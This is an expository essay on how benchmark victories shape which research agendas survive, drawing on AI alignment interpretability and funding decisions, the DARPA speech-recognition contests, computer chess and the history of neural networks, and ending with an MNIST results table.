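# How benchmark victories change which AI alignment research agendas survive

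## What is a benchmark victory, and what does it mean to abandon a research agenda?

A benchmark is a shared task with fixed data and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods or systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) research has relied heavily on benchmarks since the late 1980s. A method that clearly beats others on a respected benchmark tends to attract funding, followers and jobs, and the methods it beats may lose them. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, is a young field with dozens of competing approaches, and some have shrunk or changed course after such results. Judging whether a result justified the change requires knowing what the score measured and what happened to the approach afterwards.

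### The parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break a benchmark into a learning problem, a standard split of the data into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, where the task is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image. Entrants may use the training images however they like, and the metric is the share of unseen test images that their program labels correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers treat MNIST as solved.

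Written out, the error of a model $f$ on an evaluation set $D_e$ is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),\, y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ the right answer and $\ell$ the penalty for the model's answer. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong digit and 0 for a right one, $\hat{R}$ is simply the fraction wrong. What people usually want is the error on fresh cases of the same kind. The formula gives a good estimate of that if the test data had no influence on the model, the test cases are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them.

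Sponsors of contests in the common task framework hid the test data to meet the first condition. Many later benchmarks did not hide it. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that statistics prescribed locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning practitioners put them on the internet. This did less damage than theory predicted. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the best-known image-recognition benchmark, from new pictures. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new set, but their ranking stayed the same. So a model's rank is usually more reliable than its score.

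The baseline is the existing, usually simpler, method that a new method has to beat. A new method with 90% accuracy is impressive if the baseline gets 70%, but pointless if the baseline gets 95% at a tenth of the cost. A method has a head-to-head win when it outscores a rival on the same benchmark.

### What a score compares

Benchmarks are appealing because they test every system under the same conditions. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) points out that this lets evaluators attribute differences in the results to the systems themselves. But each system combines an idea with the tuning, data, hardware and staff time that went into it, and the leaderboard gives only one score for the combination.

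Benchmark results can depend heavily on factors other than the method being tested, as comparisons of optimizers show. An optimizer is the rule by which training adjusts a network's parameters, and the standard one for language models has long been AdamW. Many papers have proposed replacements, typically claiming to reach the same quality 1.4 to 2 times faster. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retested ten of them against AdamW, tuning all eleven with equal care. The best challengers were about 1.4 times faster on a model of 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. Much of the gap between the claimed and measured speedups came from poorly tuned baselines. Several earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, and changing just the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) made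 AdamW itself up to twice as fast on a small model.

The amount of training data and the hardware also affected the results. The optimizer Muon led when the models trained on modest amounts of text, but two others overtook it when the amount of text per parameter rose eightfold. A second team, testing at about the same time, ranked the optimizers differently. Wen and colleagues suspect that much of the disagreement comes from batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments. The other team seems to have worked on one to eight graphics processors, where small batches make sense. Wen's team had 128 specialised chips, which only large batches can use fully. Both choices are reasonable, but they favour different methods.

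A fair comparison also takes weeks of work, because researchers have to tune the rival method as well as their own, and those with a new idea to publish have little reason to do so. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compared optimizers on four tasks and found that on two of them nothing beat AdamW once it was tuned as carefully as its challengers. On a third, the margins were tiny.

Some benchmark wins are real. On the fourth task in that comparison, two challengers won by a clear margin. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) attributes most of the reported gain from one modification of Muon to a poorly tuned baseline, but it also finds a small real advantage that grows with model size. Wen and colleagues saw the opposite trend for whole optimizers. A test at a single model size can therefore overstate or understate the benefit of a new idea. A head-to-head win is best read as showing that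 a particular version of one method, with a particular amount of effort behind it, beat a particular version of another.

### Alignment and its agendas

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and officials discussed, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it an open scientific problem. People also disagree about what alignment means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies one usage in which a system counts as aligned if it reliably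 carries out the tasks that users give it. Under that usage, an ordinary test of competence is also a test of alignment, though not for anyone worried about what a system wants or what it would do unobserved.

A research agenda is a line of work with its own goal, methods and reasons for expecting success. The boundaries between agendas are loose. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey by Arb Research, sorts the field into about 70 agendas and notes that an agenda may be united by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Entries typically give a theory of change (how the work is supposed to make AI safer), some names, the funders and a guess at the number of full-time staff. The entry for "Guaranteed-Safe AI", for example, covers work on AI systems whose outputs come with a quantitative guarantee that they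 comply with a formal safety specification. It lists funders, four critics, five outputs for the year and an estimated staff of 10 to 100.

Two families of agendas often come up in arguments about benchmarks. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computation. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a system meets a written specification for every input in a stated range.

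### Three routes from a result to an agenda

The most direct way a benchmark can lead researchers to abandon an agenda is by showing that a rival method works better. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features that people may be able to name, and for a time much of interpretability research focused on them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the same activations to detect one labelled property, in this case harmful intent in a user's request. The probes did better, and the team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". Other researchers had run into the same problem. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers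 tried hard to find a strong baseline, and then the improvement disappeared.

An agenda can also change course without losing to anything. A capability milestone is a result showing that AI systems in general can do more than expected, and it can make planned research look unnecessary. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, had planned to give £18m to a non-profit to develop the machine learning side of its formal verification programme, as the page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still describes. By late November 2025 the agency had cancelled that strand. The programme director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that many of the capabilities in question would probably arrive "soon by default". The same progress made other work more urgent. Dalrymple now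 wanted to broaden the programme's mathematical tools, and proposed a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, partly because capable AI enables more people to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks.

The remaining route is slow and starts when an agenda has no benchmark result. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that the case for a new machine learning algorithm largely depends on outperforming the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. Some alignment agendas have nothing to test on a benchmark. Agent foundations, which looks for mathematical definitions of concepts such as agency and optimization, has no obvious test set, so its researchers can't show funders or prospective students improving scores. Even sympathetic observers overlook such work. Arb Research says that it tries to include early-stage, hard-to-read research but mostly fails, capturing "legible work on legible problems".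 It is difficult to establish how much this harms an agenda, because there is no record of grants that nobody applied for.

### Four ways for an agenda to end

"Abandoned" is a loose word for several different outcomes, which leave different traces.

| Ending | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation | Someone shows that a claim the agenda depends on is false | A proof, or fair tests by separate groups that the agenda's supporters cannot answer |
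| Deprioritisation | People cut their effort without claiming that the agenda has failed | A team announcement with reasons, then fewer staff or papers from that team |
| Absorption | The methods or goals carry on inside another approach | The same people and techniques turning up under a new name |
| Loss of funding | The money stops, whatever the results were | Grants cancelled or not renewed while researchers still want to do the work |

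Refutation is probably the rarest way for a research agenda to end, though outsiders tend to assume it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple baselines could match SAEs in several uses where SAEs had first looked promising, but they could not rule out that SAEs would be useful on other tasks. The DeepMind team likewise wrote that it did not think SAEs were useless, and it kept them in its toolkit. SAE research was therefore deprioritised, and perhaps partly absorbed into another agenda. Arb Research's survey has a separate entry for "pragmatic interpretability", which applies lightweight tools to concrete safety problems, and lists Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind statement, under it. If someone working on that agenda uses an SAE to debug a dataset, the work no longer looks like SAE research.

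ARIA's decision is harder to classify. For the teams bidding for the £18m, it was a loss of funding. The programme kept the money and spent it elsewhere. Dalrymple expected the big AI companies to do much of the cancelled research anyway, which is a kind of absorption. The label depends on whether "the agenda" means the people, the programme or the goal. None of the labels establishes whether stopping was premature, meaning that the evidence available at the time did not justify it given the costs and possible gains of continuing.

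### What the evidence can bear

Budgets are the best evidence when they are available. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* states how much money went to the tools strand and why. Few funders are so explicit. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* aimed to show how much money each agenda had received but reported that "this proves to be hard". The 2025 edition doesn't collate public funding figures.

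Headcounts are mostly guesses. If an agenda is estimated to employ "10 to 100" people, half of them could leave without changing the estimate. In a discussion of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), its author said that the figures for non-technical organisations relied on guessing what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on AI safety.

Publication counts trail decisions by months or more. Arb Research lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, the heading that covers SAEs, for the year to November 2025. No other interpretability heading has as many, even though the DeepMind team stepped back that year. Counts also depend on how they are compiled. The survey grew from about 300 links to about 800 in one year, partly because the compilers searched more thoroughly, and they also split and merged agendas. The compilers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. If papers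 grow at that rate, an agenda with steady output looks healthy but loses a sixth of its share every year.

Of these sources, only team announcements regularly include reasons. But they are people's accounts of their own decisions, and they come only from teams that choose to publish them.

Even if the records show a decline soon after a famous result, the result may not have caused it. Funders may already have been losing interest, or another event may have happened in the same months. Economists address this problem with an event study, which tracks an affected group and a comparison group before and after a known date. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) used this method to test whether AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, made structural biologists more likely to work with computer scientists. The study used 2019 as its base year and checked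 that the groups had followed roughly parallel trends beforehand. It found no statistically significant effect in 2020, which it attributed to the delay before papers appear, so looking only at that year could have missed a later effect. The estimated effect then declined from 2022 to 2024, perhaps because easier tools had made the computer scientists less necessary.

This method is hard to apply to alignment agendas because many have a few dozen researchers or fewer, the same people appear under several headings, and it is hard to find a comparison group that the result did not affect. A more realistic standard is that the people who made the decision named the result at the time, money or staff moved afterwards, and similar agendas that the result did not affect did not shrink in the same way. Even the first condition tends to be hard to establish for a single result. Smith and colleagues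 called their own probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and cited negative findings by several other groups. Dalrymple pointed to the last four or five leading models, all of them better than expected, and said that no single one had driven the decision. In both cases the people responsible described a run of results, so close timing alone is not enough to show that one benchmark victory ended an agenda.

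## How did contests in speech and chess redirect early AI?

### Funding before shared tests

For roughly its first thirty years, AI had few shared tests, so funding for a research agenda could not depend on its scores. The main American funder was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs how ARPA chose what to support, using archives and 45 interviews. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed the agency's early computing programmes, believed in funding people rather than projects. In 1963 ARPA gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $2.2m, and much of it went to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. ARPA then gave similar sums every year to leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, with few conditions.

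Programme managers often lacked the technical knowledge to judge the results, and grant-holders had an unspoken rule against embarrassing one another in front of them. According to a history of the agency that Koch and Peterson quote, managers therefore relied on body language, sweat and whether a speaker held the other researchers' attention.

Critics had no scores to cite, so they had to argue from broken promises. The most influential was John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs. In 1966 he led the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), whose report to the National Academies was polite but pessimistic about machine translation. He was much ruder about speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He wrote that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor," and compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes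 for turning water into gasoline.

Koch and Peterson say that Pierce's criticism largely eliminated interest in funding computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986. They allow one major exception, an ambitious speech programme that ARPA began only two years after Pierce's letter.

### Harpy meets its target

In 1971 a group of scientists proposed a five-year programme with numerical goals. Raj Reddy, who led the speech group at Carnegie Mellon, lists the goals in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. A system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of requests. It could use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech.

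Reddy's group built several experimental systems and expected to throw most of them away. Hearsay-I, from 1972, had separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning, which exchanged guesses through a shared "blackboard". Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974, put all this knowledge into one probabilistic network of states and searched every path through it. Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but it was five to ten times slower.

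Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre and Reddy demonstrated in 1976, combined the two. It kept Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving between states. At each step it discarded every path that scored much worse than the best one, a technique now known as beam search. On a document-retrieval task with 1,011 words, it misunderstood 5% of requests, using about a tenth of the permitted computation. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget.

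The agenda lost support despite this success. Koch and Peterson describe the programme as "one last play" before a decade of weak funding. Harpy could recognise only sentences that fitted a restricted language fixed in advance, and its network needed a lot of memory and was hard to extend to vocabularies above 10,000 words. A sister system, Hearsay-II, was meant to cope with less predictable speech, but it misunderstood 16% of requests with a simple grammar and 26% with a more complex one. The 1971 goals also set a threshold but included no shared test recordings, so a team could pass without showing that its approach was better than anyone else's.

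### The common task framework

According to Koch and Peterson, the DARPA programme manager Allen Sears had only a small speech budget in 1985 and wanted to measure what it achieved. He proposed a competition in which each team would transcribe recordings its system had never processed. The team with the most correct words would get the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods. This became the common task framework, in which a sponsor sets a task, shares training data, keeps test data hidden and scores every entrant the same way.

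Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) credits another DARPA manager, Charles Wayne, while *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the framework to Fred Jelinek at IBM. Koch and Peterson say that Wayne took up Sears's idea and organised the first competition in 1987. But DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of that March's workshop, lists Sears as the programme manager. Wayne probably became involved later, or less formally, than Koch and Peterson suggest.

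The National Bureau of Standards, a government measurement laboratory, acted as referee. The task used a vocabulary of about 1,000 words for asking questions about naval ships. BBN, a research contractor in Massachusetts, was one of the first two contestants and the eventual winner, but it also helped to set the test. It wrote the sentences that Texas Instruments recorded people reading, and it specified the standard grammars. According to Schwartz, Barry and colleagues (1989) in *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*, BBN was given the job of specifying the grammars because its system was the first in the programme to produce reasonable results.

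### How a hidden Markov model recognises speech

BBN's system, Byblos, used hidden Markov models. Cohen, Franco and colleagues, in *Integrating Neural Networks into Computer Speech Recognition Systems*, describe such a model as a set of states, with probabilities for moving between them and, for each state, a probability distribution over outputs. In speech recognition a few states represent each basic sound, or phoneme. Phonemes chained together make words, and words make sentences. The states are "hidden" because the computer receives only the sound. Byblos cut the signal into hundredths of a second and matched each slice to the nearest of 256 stored sound patterns. For a candidate sentence $W$ and a series of patterns $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the model gives

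$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid W)=\sum_{s_1,\dots,s_T}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} a_{s_{t-1}s_t}\, b_{s_t}(x_t)$$

where $a$ is the probability of moving from one state to the next and $b$ is the probability that a state produces the observed pattern. The sum covers every possible route through the states. The recogniser looks for the sentence with the highest value of this quantity multiplied by $P(W)$, the probability of the sentence before anyone speaks. Exact search over all sentences is impossible, so real systems approximate it.

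Training adjusts $a$ and $b$ to fit recorded speech. Schwartz and colleagues stress that it needs only a list of the words spoken, so nobody has to mark where each phoneme begins. That made extra recordings easy to use. With more of them, BBN could give each phoneme several versions, depending on the sounds next to it. On an early task with 334 words, this raised accuracy from 76% to 90%. More recordings improve hand-written rules much less, because an expert has to study the recordings and write better rules.

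### What the 1987 and 1988 contests compared

In Koch and Peterson's simple account, BBN's hidden Markov model narrowly beat a "symbolic, rule-based AI system" from Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon in 1987, to general surprise. The next year five more teams joined, and the statistical approach won decisively. Koch and Peterson give no scores for either contest. One of their interviewees, John Makhoul, had helped to build BBN's models and co-wrote BBN's final report.

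David Pallett ran the tests at the National Bureau of Standards, and his record of them is harder to read as a head-to-head win. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) identifies Carnegie Mellon's first entry as a system named Angel. In March 1987 BBN reported Byblos's results on 100 sentences from four speakers, and about a month later Carnegie Mellon reported Angel's results on a different 100 sentences from ten speakers. Byblos had trained on about half an hour of speech from each of its four test speakers, while Angel had not trained on any of its test speakers. BBN later estimated that testing on new speakers doubles or triples the error rate. A narrow lead for Byblos under those conditions would be poor evidence against Angel's approach.

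The scoring was not uniform either. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) let each team use its own scoring software and choose a suitable grammar. The recordings were new to the systems, but both teams already had the full list of sentences from which Pallett drew the tests. He warned that some grammars had been fitted to that list, including the test sentences.

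The later rounds were better. For October 1987 Pallett's laboratory distributed standard scoring software, and the tests for known and unknown speakers had 100 sentences in common. In June 1988, for the first time, both kinds of system had to process the same 300 sentences from 12 speakers. The table gives the surviving scores for BBN's system and for Sphinx, a second system from Carnegie Mellon. Sphinx's figures come from *The SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and colleagues, 1989). The grammar in the third column is BBN's "word-pair" grammar, a list of which words may follow which. It reduces the recogniser's choices for each word from about 1,000 to the equivalent of about 60.

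| System and date | Speakers | Word errors with grammar | Word errors without grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byblos, March 1987 | 4, all known to the system | 10% | 35% |
| Byblos, October 1987 | 8, all known to the system | 7.5% | 32% |
| Byblos, mid-1988 | 12, all known to the system | 3.4% | 16.2% |
| Sphinx, 1989 | New to the system | 4% | 18% |

The choice of speaker affected error rates about as much as a year of research did. In the March 1987 trials, Byblos had an error rate of 10% on the official speakers but under 2% on two members of BBN's staff, who presumably spoke more carefully. That September, Sears, Pallett and a third visitor tested the system in person. It got 4.4% of Sears's words wrong, 5% of Pallett's and 12% of the other man's.

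Faster computers also helped. Before the 1988 test, BBN rewrote Byblos for new workstations, where it ran about ten times faster. The team could then use more information about the sound and try many more settings, which it tuned partly on the October 1987 test sentences. The error rate halved. Some of that gain came from the hardware and the tuning, and none came from switching to hidden Markov models, which Byblos already used.

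### Was Carnegie Mellon's entry rule-based?

Angel, the system that Carnegie Mellon presented at the March 1987 workshop, can roughly be described as rule-based. It used more than 150 hand-written rules to work out the different ways people might pronounce each word, then compared those pronunciations with the sounds it had detected. But it also weighed the probability of each sound, so it was not purely symbolic.

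The label is wrong as a description of the university. In *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, Reddy explains that his group explored both a knowledge-engineering approach and a statistical one. The group demonstrated its statistical system, Sphinx, which also used hidden Markov models, in 1987. Carnegie Mellon reported test results for Sphinx in April 1988, and Pallett names Angel only in connection with the first test. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which ran the tests that spring, also worked with hidden Markov models. Several of the main competitors were using the same basic method by the time the contests became fair, so it is hard to find the decisive defeat of a rule-based system that Koch and Peterson describe.

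The best evidence against the rules comes from the statistical systems themselves. BBN tried giving Byblos several pronunciations for each word and was surprised to find that one worked best. Extra pronunciations made different words look more alike, and the models had already learned from recordings how a sound changes with its neighbours. Other teams were using ten or more pronunciations per word. At BBN's suggestion, Carnegie Mellon removed the alternatives from Sphinx, and its performance "improved dramatically". This is a cleaner test than the contest of March 1987 because it changed only one component of a system.

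Some expert knowledge survived in Sphinx. *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system*, by Lee, Hon and Reddy, describes several ways of adding knowledge about speech to the models, including word durations. Sphinx also had special models for short grammatical words. In the previous section's terms, the statistical agenda absorbed part of the older one. The group also kept the same leader, Reddy, throughout.

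The winning idea predated the contests. Dragon had used a Markov model at Carnegie Mellon thirteen years before the first DARPA test. Makhoul told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to dismiss the approach as "dumb engineering", when computers were too slow and recordings too scarce to show what it could do. The contests began as both problems were easing, and they publicly scored the performance of a method that had been neglected.

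### From speech to language

By 1989 the statistical approach was standard among the leading speech groups. Lee, Rabiner and colleagues at Bell Labs reported that several systems could recognise 90% to 95% of words from any speaker on a 1,000-word task, and listed hidden Markov models among the reasons.

BBN had meanwhile compared statistical grammars with rule-based ones. A grammar built from one set of sentence patterns could not parse any of the patterns the researchers had held back, and a more general version parsed 65% of them. Every such grammar forbids sentences its authors did not foresee. BBN's statistical grammar allowed any sequence of words but gave some a higher probability. On new test data, a recogniser had an error rate of 10% with the statistical grammar and 22% with the word-pair grammar, although both grammars left it with about the same number of choices. Part of the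 gap was because the word-pair grammar had ruled out some of the correct answers.

Machine translation, the field ALPAC had discouraged, also turned to statistical methods. IBM researchers published their approach in 1990 and the detailed mathematics in 1993. The contest format spread too. DARPA and the renamed standards laboratory started the Text Retrieval Conference in 1992, with shared tasks for searching documents. Similar evaluations followed for extracting facts from text and identifying which sense of a word a writer meant.

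Orr and Kang report that some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA funding, so money doesn't fully explain the spread. Many researchers hated the idea at first, and one compared it to "being in first grade again". But a shared test set was useful in daily work. Raji and colleagues note that researchers could now check an experiment every hour, instead of updating their results about twice a year. Methods that a computer could retrain and rescore overnight suited that routine much better than methods that needed an expert to revise their rules.

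It is uncertain how much of this the contests caused. Picone, writing soon afterwards in *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models*, dated the technology's maturity from the arrival of Markov models in the mid-1970s, well before the first contest. Koch and Peterson's count of papers can't settle the question because it starts too late, in 1993. The contests probably sped up a change that better computers and larger collections of recordings had already made likely.

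### Chess and the reward for deep search

Chess, which already had rules, ratings and a human champion to beat, attracted AI researchers from the start. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Raji and colleagues, citing the historian Nathan Ensmenger, write that chess became part of the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union and a measure of national technological achievement. Speech researchers used chess too, in Hearsay-I, which could take spoken moves and rejected interpretations that made no sense on the board.

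A chess program typically considers each of its possible moves, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions, then works backwards, assuming that both players choose what is best for them. If a player has about 35 legal moves at each turn, looking six turns ahead produces $35^6$, or about 1.8 billion, final positions. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this number by skipping lines of play that one side would never allow, in the best case to $2 \times 35^3 - 1$, or about 86,000. With pruning, faster computers let programs look further ahead, and programs that looked further ahead usually won.

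Ensmenger argues that competition pushed computer chess towards deep search. Many early researchers had hoped that chess would reveal how people think. A grandmaster considers only a few promising moves, and explaining how grandmasters choose them would have been a discovery about the mind. But a program that imitated this selectivity badly would lose to one that simply examined more positions. Tournaments scored only the results of games, so researchers who wanted to win had good reason to build faster machines.

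IBM's Deep Blue took this approach as far as anyone had. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. Its special-purpose chips examined around 200 million positions per second. It also relied on grandmasters, who had helped prepare its openings and adjust how it judged positions. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine.

The victory achieved the agenda's most famous goal, and search had worked so well at chess that there was much less reason to keep pursuing it. Chess programs kept improving, and within about a decade ordinary computers could beat the best human players, but chess no longer served as a grand challenge for AI. Many researchers interested in games turned to Go, where a player often has more than 200 legal moves and deep search of this kind worked badly.

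Deep Blue showed researchers that a machine could play chess at the highest level without the general intellectual ability that people had reasonably assumed the game required. This was less than Simon's generation had hoped to learn about intelligence, and Deep Blue's chess chips were useless for anything else. John McCarthy, who helped to found AI, had once hoped that chess would serve the field as the fruit fly served genetics. He complained that researchers had instead behaved like geneticists who spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

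## How did neural networks survive losing and then displace their rivals?

The statistical methods that won DARPA's speech contests had been out of fashion for about a decade, but neural networks were out of fashion for much longer. They fell out of favour in the 1960s, came back in the late 1980s, declined again from the mid-1990s, and came to dominate most of AI research after 2012. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, are adjusted during training until the network gives the right outputs. This basic idea changed much less over those fifty years than the computers and the data did.

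### The proof against the perceptron

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, a machine for recognising images. It had 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" and 8 outputs. Each association unit combined signals from at most 40 sensors through fixed connections. An output unit switched on for an image $x$ if

$$\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x) > \theta$$

where $\varphi_i(x)$ is the signal from association unit $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $\theta$ is a threshold. Training changed only the weights $w_i$, so the machine had a single layer that could learn.

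Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT set out to show what such machines could not do. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) was a set of theorems, with no test data and no scores. The simplest case is "exclusive or", where the output should be on if exactly one of two inputs is on. With the inputs connected directly to the output, the weights would have to satisfy

$$0 \le \theta,\qquad w_1 > \theta,\qquad w_2 > \theta,\qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

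The middle two conditions give $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \ge \theta$, which contradicts the last one. No choice of weights works, so more training cannot help.

Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* how the book extended this to whole images. The network can tell whether the number of black squares is odd or even only if at least one association unit is connected to every sensor. That requirement defeats the purpose of the design, which was to combine many small pieces of local evidence.

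The second result concerns whether a perceptron can tell if a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Suppose each association unit covers only a small patch of the image, and the figure is so long that no patch reaches both ends. Minsky and Papert drew four versions of it. The first is in separate pieces, so its total must be at or below the threshold. Redrawing either end alone joins the pieces, so each of these changes must raise the total above the threshold. Redrawing both ends separates the pieces again, but because no patch reaches both ends, the total includes both increases, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

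The theorems did not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Researchers already knew that one extra unit between the inputs and the output is enough to compute "exclusive or", but they lacked a good way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called testing that judgement an important problem. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that the single-layer machine had been a "temporary handhold". He added that people, too, can't see at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even.

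### Did the book end the funding?

Minsky later said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had been published by 1969 and that the book put a stop to them. Olazaran's chronology suggests the book was less decisive. A group at the Stanford Research Institute, which had built a neural machine called Minos, left the field when its funding ran out in 1966. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had moved to adaptive signal processing, where its techniques were doing well.

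Rosenblatt carried on, mainly with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, recalled that it could offer $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands, or even millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book came out. A colleague at Cornell remembered Rosenblatt having much larger grants, which disappeared after Congress required military research to have a direct military use. The two accounts may cover different projects, since Rosenblatt also studied memory in rats, but neither Denicoff nor the colleague blamed the book for his funding problems.

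Olazaran concludes that *Perceptrons* was the last push in a dispute that neural network researchers were already losing. Its arguments were well known by the mid-1960s and had done some of their damage before the book came out in 1969. But rising support for symbolic AI, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols by rules, mattered at least as much. In a later article, Olazaran argues that people came to believe the book had refuted the whole neural network approach because symbolic AI was gaining institutional power.

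Olazaran assumes that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, and readers who reject that premise may discount some of this interpretation. The premise doesn't affect the funding dates or the gap between what the theorems proved and what people took them to prove. Minsky and Papert refuted a claim about single-layer machines, but the wider agenda lost its funding and most of its researchers for several reasons, including their failure to train machines with more layers.

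Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. During the 1970s a few researchers kept working on neural networks, including Teuvo Kohonen and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Much of this work was in neuroscience or psychology and had little connection to the main AI laboratories.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a practical way to train several layers. It calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the network's error $E$. For the weight $w_{ij}$ from unit $i$ to unit $j$,

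$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ij}} = a_i\,\delta_j, \qquad \delta_j = f'(z_j)\sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k$$

where $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $z_j$ is the total input to unit $j$, $f$ is the function that turns a unit's input into its output, and the sum runs over the units that $j$ feeds. The computer works out $\delta$ for the output layer first, then works backwards. The method needs a smooth $f$, because an all-or-nothing threshold has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Seventeen years after *Perceptrons*, the "sterile" extension worked.

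### Support vector machines and the digits test

The next challenge to neural networks came from Bell Labs, the laboratory that was using them most successfully. Yann LeCun's group there developed convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a stroke detector that the network learns in one corner works everywhere. Vladimir Vapnik, who joined Bell Labs in 1990, developed the theory behind the support vector machine (SVM).

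An SVM separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. If each example $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the basic version solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\ \ge\ 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

and the gap is $2/\lVert w\rVert$ wide. Replacing the product $w \cdot x_i$ with a suitable function, called a kernel, allows curved boundaries. This problem has no false optimum for the computer to get stuck in. Backpropagation gives no such assurance, and Koch and Peterson describe the training of neural networks at the time as fiddly, art-like work that could take several attempts.

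MNIST, the set of handwritten digits from the first section, gave both methods the same 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists results up to 2012, and the table shows a selection of them. "Altered copies" are training images that researchers shifted or distorted to produce more examples.

| Method | Year | Altered copies? | Test error |
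|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, 300 hidden units | 1998 | No | 4.7% |
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | 1998 | No | 1.4% |
| Convolutional network (LeNet-5) | 1998 | No | 0.95% |
| Convolutional network (LeNet-5) | 1998 | Yes | 0.8% |
| SVM | 1998 | Yes | 0.8% |
| Three convolutional networks combined | 1998 | Yes | 0.7% |
| SVM | 2002 | Yes | 0.56% |
| Convolutional network | 2003 | Yes | 0.4% |
| 35 convolutional networks combined | 2012 | Yes | 0.23% |

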